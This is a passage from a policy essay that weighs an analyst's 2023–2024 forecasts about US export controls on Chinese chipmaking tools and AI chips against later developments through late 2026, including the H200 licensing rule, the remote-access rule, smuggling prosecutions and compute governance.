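Lithography was the exception. In June 2023 the Dutch restricted immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, which still let ASML sell its 1980Di, a machine suitable for 10 nm logic. In October the United States raised the limit to 2.4 nm, which made the rule stricter because it now covered less precise machines too. Fuller thought the new limit could stop logic at 14 nm if officials enforced it, and might also keep DRAM makers from reaching 18 nm. He thought it would do little to restrict NAND, which needs less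 advanced lithography. He expected ASML and its Japanese rival Nikon to keep shipping such machines with software that limited their precision.

To enforce the new limit, Washington also changed its rule on American content. BIS set the content threshold at zero, but only for lithography machines that fell between the Dutch and American overlay limits and were meant for producing advanced chips. The United States could therefore block the 1980Di, which the Dutch rule had let through. Fuller overstated the change when he wrote that any lithography machine with "even a smidgen" of American content now came under a US veto.

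### The toolmakers' objections

The industry's main complaint in 2022 was that the controls covered too much. SIA (2024), the trade association for US chip companies, asked BIS to consider the harm caused by "regulatory complexity, uncertainty, and burden". One exporter told BIS that its engineers had stopped all operations while it waited for permission. Others warned that companies unsure whether a Chinese fab was restricted would give up legal sales, or lose them to foreign competitors while BIS considered an application. They asked for a list of the restricted fabs. BIS agreed that listing companies was better where possible, but said exporters would still have to check unlisted ones themselves.

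A more serious objection is that tighter rules encourage customers to "design out" American products. If a Japanese tool can do the same job, an American toolmaker loses the sale and the Chinese fab still gets its machine. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* finds that Chinese firms are also developing new technologies that avoid American tools.

This is a good argument against restricting tools that several countries make, especially if the allies don't join in. It is weaker for tools that only American firms can supply, and weaker still as a reason to ignore a false order. A list of restricted fabs, which the companies themselves wanted, would also have made enforcement easier. In 2023, Fuller was mostly concerned with enforcing the existing limits on advanced chips.

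### Fuller's three scenarios

Fuller ended the November article with three scenarios for logic and DRAM chips. He expected all three to start slowly, because the machines China bought in 2023 would help it for about a year whatever the US government did.

| US policy | SMIC | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | Falls back from 7 nm to 14 nm as its tools wear out | Probably fails to reach 18 nm |
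| Some licensing | Maintains 7 nm and perhaps expands it somewhat | Reaches 18 nm |
| Loose licensing | Expands advanced production on a larger scale | Expands 18 nm production |

Fuller thought strict controls or some licensing were much more likely than a return to loose licensing, because the Commerce Department was already under scrutiny and neither party in Congress would welcome a large expansion at SMIC. He also expected BIS to stay strict with YMTC in every case. He noted a debate about whether SMIC could make 5 nm chips with the tools it had, and considered it possible.

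SMIC did not fall back to 14 nm. In February 2024, Fuller himself told the Cambridge seminar that China could make 5 nm chips. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC has processed tens of thousands of wafers for a Huawei AI chip. In June 2026, AEI found that SMIC and Huawei were still acquiring older immersion machines and adapting them. AEI's forecast of millions of high-end logic chips in 2026 implies regular production.

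The middle scenario fits best, although SMIC's expansion looks larger than the modest one Fuller had in mind. American Affairs describes pressure on SMIC to make Huawei's most advanced designs by "stretching existing foreign equipment to its limits", which SMIC would have less need to do if it could easily buy better machines. AEI also puts Huawei's production at only a fraction of what the US-led industry makes. American toolmakers' high sales in China in 2025 don't necessarily mean that the loose scenario came true, because much of that money may have come from mature fabs, which Fuller did not want to restrict.

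Fuller probably relied too much on machines wearing out. His strict scenario required SMIC's tools to deteriorate without servicing, but CNAS, a Washington research institute, found in 2026 that ASML was still servicing machines in China. His scenarios also depended mainly on what Washington licensed, while the most important machines were Dutch. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* (2025) concludes that allied governments generally have the power to add controls on chip tools. Where they have not matched the US rules, part of the reason is limited willingness to act and limited capacity to enforce.

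Washington has since closed some of the gaps Fuller described. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the Foreign Direct Product Rule through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The wider rule makes it harder for SMIC to order tools through a related company. Congress later raised BIS's budget for the 2026 financial year by 23 percent and set aside several million dollars for enforcing semiconductor controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

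Parts were still a problem in November 2025, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on loopholes for chipmaking tools and their components. McGuire (2025) argued for stronger controls at the hearing in *Protecting the Foundation*. The Applied Materials penalty followed three months later, for exports that began before Fuller wrote about loose licensing.

Fuller's more favourable judgment in September 2024 concerned limits on expansion, so SMIC's 7 nm production does not by itself contradict it. But his forecast runs into the 2030s, and the several hundred DUV machines already in China give SMIC and Huawei considerable room to expand before then.

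## AI chips and the control of computing power

Chinese AI developers do not have to rely on SMIC if they can get American chips. In July 2023 Fuller thought they were doing so fairly easily. The chips that matter most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the calculations needed to train and run AI models, and the American firm Nvidia designs the leading ones. In *Navigating the Chip War*, Fuller gave four reasons why controls on these chips had done much less than controls on tools:

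- Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just under the limits, and Alibaba and Baidu had bought large numbers of them.
- Software and extra chips could potentially make up for the limit on how fast chips exchanged data.
- Chinese firms could rent the best chips in data centres outside the United States.
- Smugglers were bringing the best chips into China, where journalists had found them in electronics markets.

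Fuller made these points in two paragraphs and gave no figures. His main articles since then are about chipmaking tools, so he may no longer hold this view. The US government has acted on all four problems since 2023, although it has also loosened some limits.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

Developers train a large model by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. The October 2022 rule restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data, so Nvidia could make a chip legal to sell to China by slowing its connections to other chips.

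Fuller doubted that slower connections would hold Alibaba and Baidu back much. CSIS later came to a similar view, finding that BIS had put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated what developers could do, however inefficiently, with large numbers of weaker chips. Manufacturers could also understate the speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust. In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed to decide which chips to restrict, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*.

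Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, complied with the new limits, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank critical of the controls. The H20's fast memory made it useful for running models. China reportedly imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips legally in 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). The US commerce secretary expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. So more than a year later, China still got most of its legal supply of good AI chips through sales of downgraded chips, the practice Fuller had criticised.

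After blocking the H20 and then allowing it again in 2025, the Trump administration went further. In December 2025 it said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more capable chip, if the US government received 25 percent. The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level, according to Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors*. The conditions are strict:

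- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the supplier ships to customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen remote users, and the chips may not go to military users.

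The H200 is made abroad, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before selling them to China under this rule. A 25 percent tariff applies when they enter, which is probably how the government means to collect its share.

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that exports at the full cap would raise China's total processing power by over 250 percent compared with its projected level for 2026. But Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that China had received no H200s by April 2026. Feith, who supports tighter controls, thinks Beijing may want Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips. Some buyers may also be waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, or already getting better chips in other ways.

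In 2023, Fuller assumed that Chinese buyers would want Nvidia's chips. By December 2026, Beijing was trying to do without them to build up its own industry, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. If that policy lasts, looser American licensing may add less to China's computing power than the cap allows.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it rents in a Malaysian data centre, without the chips entering China. Fuller thought the United States probably could not regulate such rentals, because it would have to extend its law in ways that other countries would resist.

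The US government had long held that selling cloud computing was not an export, as Mondaq notes. Chinese companies soon took advantage of this. The AI company iFlyTek, for example, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

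Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May that BIS could already restrict rentals by attaching conditions to chips when they were exported, but had not done so. Carnegie suggested that this might be deliberate, because rentals let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing and kept them as customers of American firms.

For about a year, subsidiaries of Chinese companies in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently even buy servers full of Blackwell chips outright. According to Feith, the Biden administration had moved the restrictions on such sales into its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025 without formally replacing it, which seems to have allowed the sales. On 31 May 2026 BIS said that these sales needed a licence.

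The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the remote rental of AI chips in November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed its work on the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains who needs a licence. The requirement covers anyone who exports a controlled chip, or transfers one abroad, knowing it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or to Chinese-owned companies based elsewhere.

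"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing speed. An H200 scores between 14,000 and 17,500, so roughly 700 to 850 of them reach the threshold. That is very few for a leading developer. IAPS estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, would need 280,000 H200s to match the computing power that the American company xAI had at its Colossus 2 data centre in March.

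Linked data centres count as one towards the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

Fuller was therefore too pessimistic about whether Washington could regulate foreign data centres. BIS regulated them by controlling what happens to the chips, without having to treat cloud computing as an export. He may still be right about the diplomatic difficulty, since the rule is only weeks old and depends partly on data centre operators in other countries.

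BIS has a harder time controlling chips inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if its parent is foreign. CBS News reported in November 2026, in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, that at least two of Nvidia's California customers had Chinese owners. Their ownership does not show that they broke any rule or that anyone in China used the chips.

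### Smuggling and the Megaspeed investigation

The smuggling Fuller mentioned in 2023 has turned out to be a major source of China's computing power. Feith cites an independent analysis estimating that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate is about 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. The estimates vary more than fivefold, so they support the conclusion that smuggling is large more strongly than they support any particular figure.

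Prosecutors have become more active. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. The Department of Justice (2026) said in November that it had charged seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Charges don't establish guilt or show how much smuggling goes undetected.

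The department is also conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was an Nvidia customer. Megaspeed allegedly sent large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies (Associated Press, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*, 2026). It is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Its assets grew roughly 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion.

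The case became a political scandal in November 2026 after reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang. The New York Times reported that US officials believed Alice Huang was a Chinese spy. The attorney general said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion, and Beijing rejected the allegation. Singapore had earlier investigated Alice Huang and found insufficient evidence of a crime.

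Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. President Trump, citing the attorney general, said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). Nvidia has set up a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls, and investigations of the company continue. Members of Congress from both parties are looking into whether restricted chips reached China, according to Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*.

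These reports do not establish that Nvidia knowingly supplied chips for China, but the official timeline shows how slowly the controls can work. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, after the scandal had become public.

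### Losing access to foreign factories

In 2023, Fuller found one strong effect of the AI chip controls. Chinese designers such as Biren Technology had lost access to the advanced foreign fabs they needed to make their own AI chips. This left them dependent on Chinese fabs, and the tool controls limited what those fabs could make for them.

Huawei's 2019 AI chip, made by TSMC, was on paper the most powerful in the world, according to Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. McGuire says that after Huawei lost TSMC as its manufacturer, it made no AI chips until 2024, and that the new one was substantially worse.

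According to AI Frontiers, Huawei got around this restriction too, by working with a shell company that illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC before the supply ended in 2024. That is ten times the number of AI chips the commerce secretary expected Huawei to make in 2025. BIS now has chipmakers presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise or an approved firm designed it. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption. Losing access to foreign fabs did hurt Chinese chip designers, but less than Fuller's brief account of Biren suggests.

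### How far behind China's chips are

Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, according to the estimates Feith cites. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, still trails Nvidia's H100. The gap in production is much larger. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 1 to 2 percent of the American total of about 6.9 million.

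Huawei can connect large numbers of weaker chips, much as Fuller expected Alibaba and Baidu to do. McGuire says US officials assumed in their analysis that Huawei could do this without losing performance. But Huawei would still have to make enough chips, and McGuire thinks it probably cannot expand production enough to match the United States.

The gap in the computing power that companies can actually use is smaller, because Chinese firms also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two policies:

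| US policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent chips through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement against smuggling and rentals, and no H200 exports | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In the second scenario, Rhodium projects a 2027 American lead of 6 times without strict enforcement and double that with it. If the American total stayed about the same, roughly half of the computing power Chinese firms would have in 2027 without strict enforcement would come through routes that enforcement closes. Although this is only a projection, it supports Fuller's view that the AI chip controls leaked badly, and it suggests that closing the leaks would make a large difference, at least for a few years. By 2030 the lead depends heavily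 on how many chips China can make, and therefore on the controls on chipmaking tools.

### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

China's best AI models trail America's by much less than its chips do. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculates that the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best public closed models. The gap may be wider for some skills. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

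Critics of the controls can reasonably ask what the United States has gained from its large lead in chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. CEPA goes further, saying the restrictions hurt American exporters, sped up Chinese chip innovation and exposed the United States to retaliation over critical minerals. Jensen Huang and others argue that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology.

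Feith replies that Chinese developers' complaints and the scale of smuggling show that the controls are working. The complaints are fairly good evidence that the controls hinder Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder has said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". But smuggling supports both sides of the argument, because it shows that Chinese firms badly want American chips and that they can get them.

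The small gap between Chinese and American models is not clear evidence that computing power doesn't matter. Chinese developers trained their models partly on American chips. According to Feith, they also make large-scale use of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Closing the routes by which they get American chips would not stop distillation.

Chip shortages may also limit how many people can use a model more than they limit its quality. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. But it cites reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips were idle, so poor management may have been part of the problem. In July 2025 it concluded, much as Fuller had two years earlier, that the tool controls had significantly slowed Chinese chipmaking but the AI chip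 controls had not prevented competitive Chinese models.

### Computing power as a lever of AI governance

Some people want governments to supervise or slow the development of advanced AI by controlling compute, the processing power used to train and run models. AI methods and finished models are easy to copy, but chips have to be manufactured and shipped. Governments can count them, and only a few firms can make the best ones. Developers also need many of them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and that the number needed could reach millions by 2030.

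Export controls have become part of the debate about slowing AI down. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls argue that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows down too. They think AI may soon build its successors without human help, which could make even a short lead decisive. If they are right, a gap of a few months between models matters more than it now seems.

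Fuller's articles on the controls do not discuss AI safety or compute governance, so any lessons for those fields are inferences from his findings. Controls on chipmaking tools can limit a country's ability to make good chips in quantity, which forces it to get them from someone else. But these controls act slowly and do little about machines the country already has. Controls on finished chips can take effect at once, but they are easier to evade because chips are small enough to smuggle and foreign customers can use them remotely.

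Chips are also harder to count after they have been sold than at the factory, as the wide range of smuggling estimates shows. A government that wanted to limit compute would need to know where the chips were and who was using them. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would require chipmakers to build in ways to detect diversion. That could help curb smuggling, but a chip in a licensed data centre can still be rented to the wrong customer, so operators would have to check their customers too.

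Controls on chips and on chipmaking tools both depend on licensing, which Fuller thought had undermined the tool controls in their first year. A government can undo much of a limit on computing power by approving exports. If China accepted H200s up to the full cap, legal sales could add far more to its computing power than smuggling had by the end of 2025.
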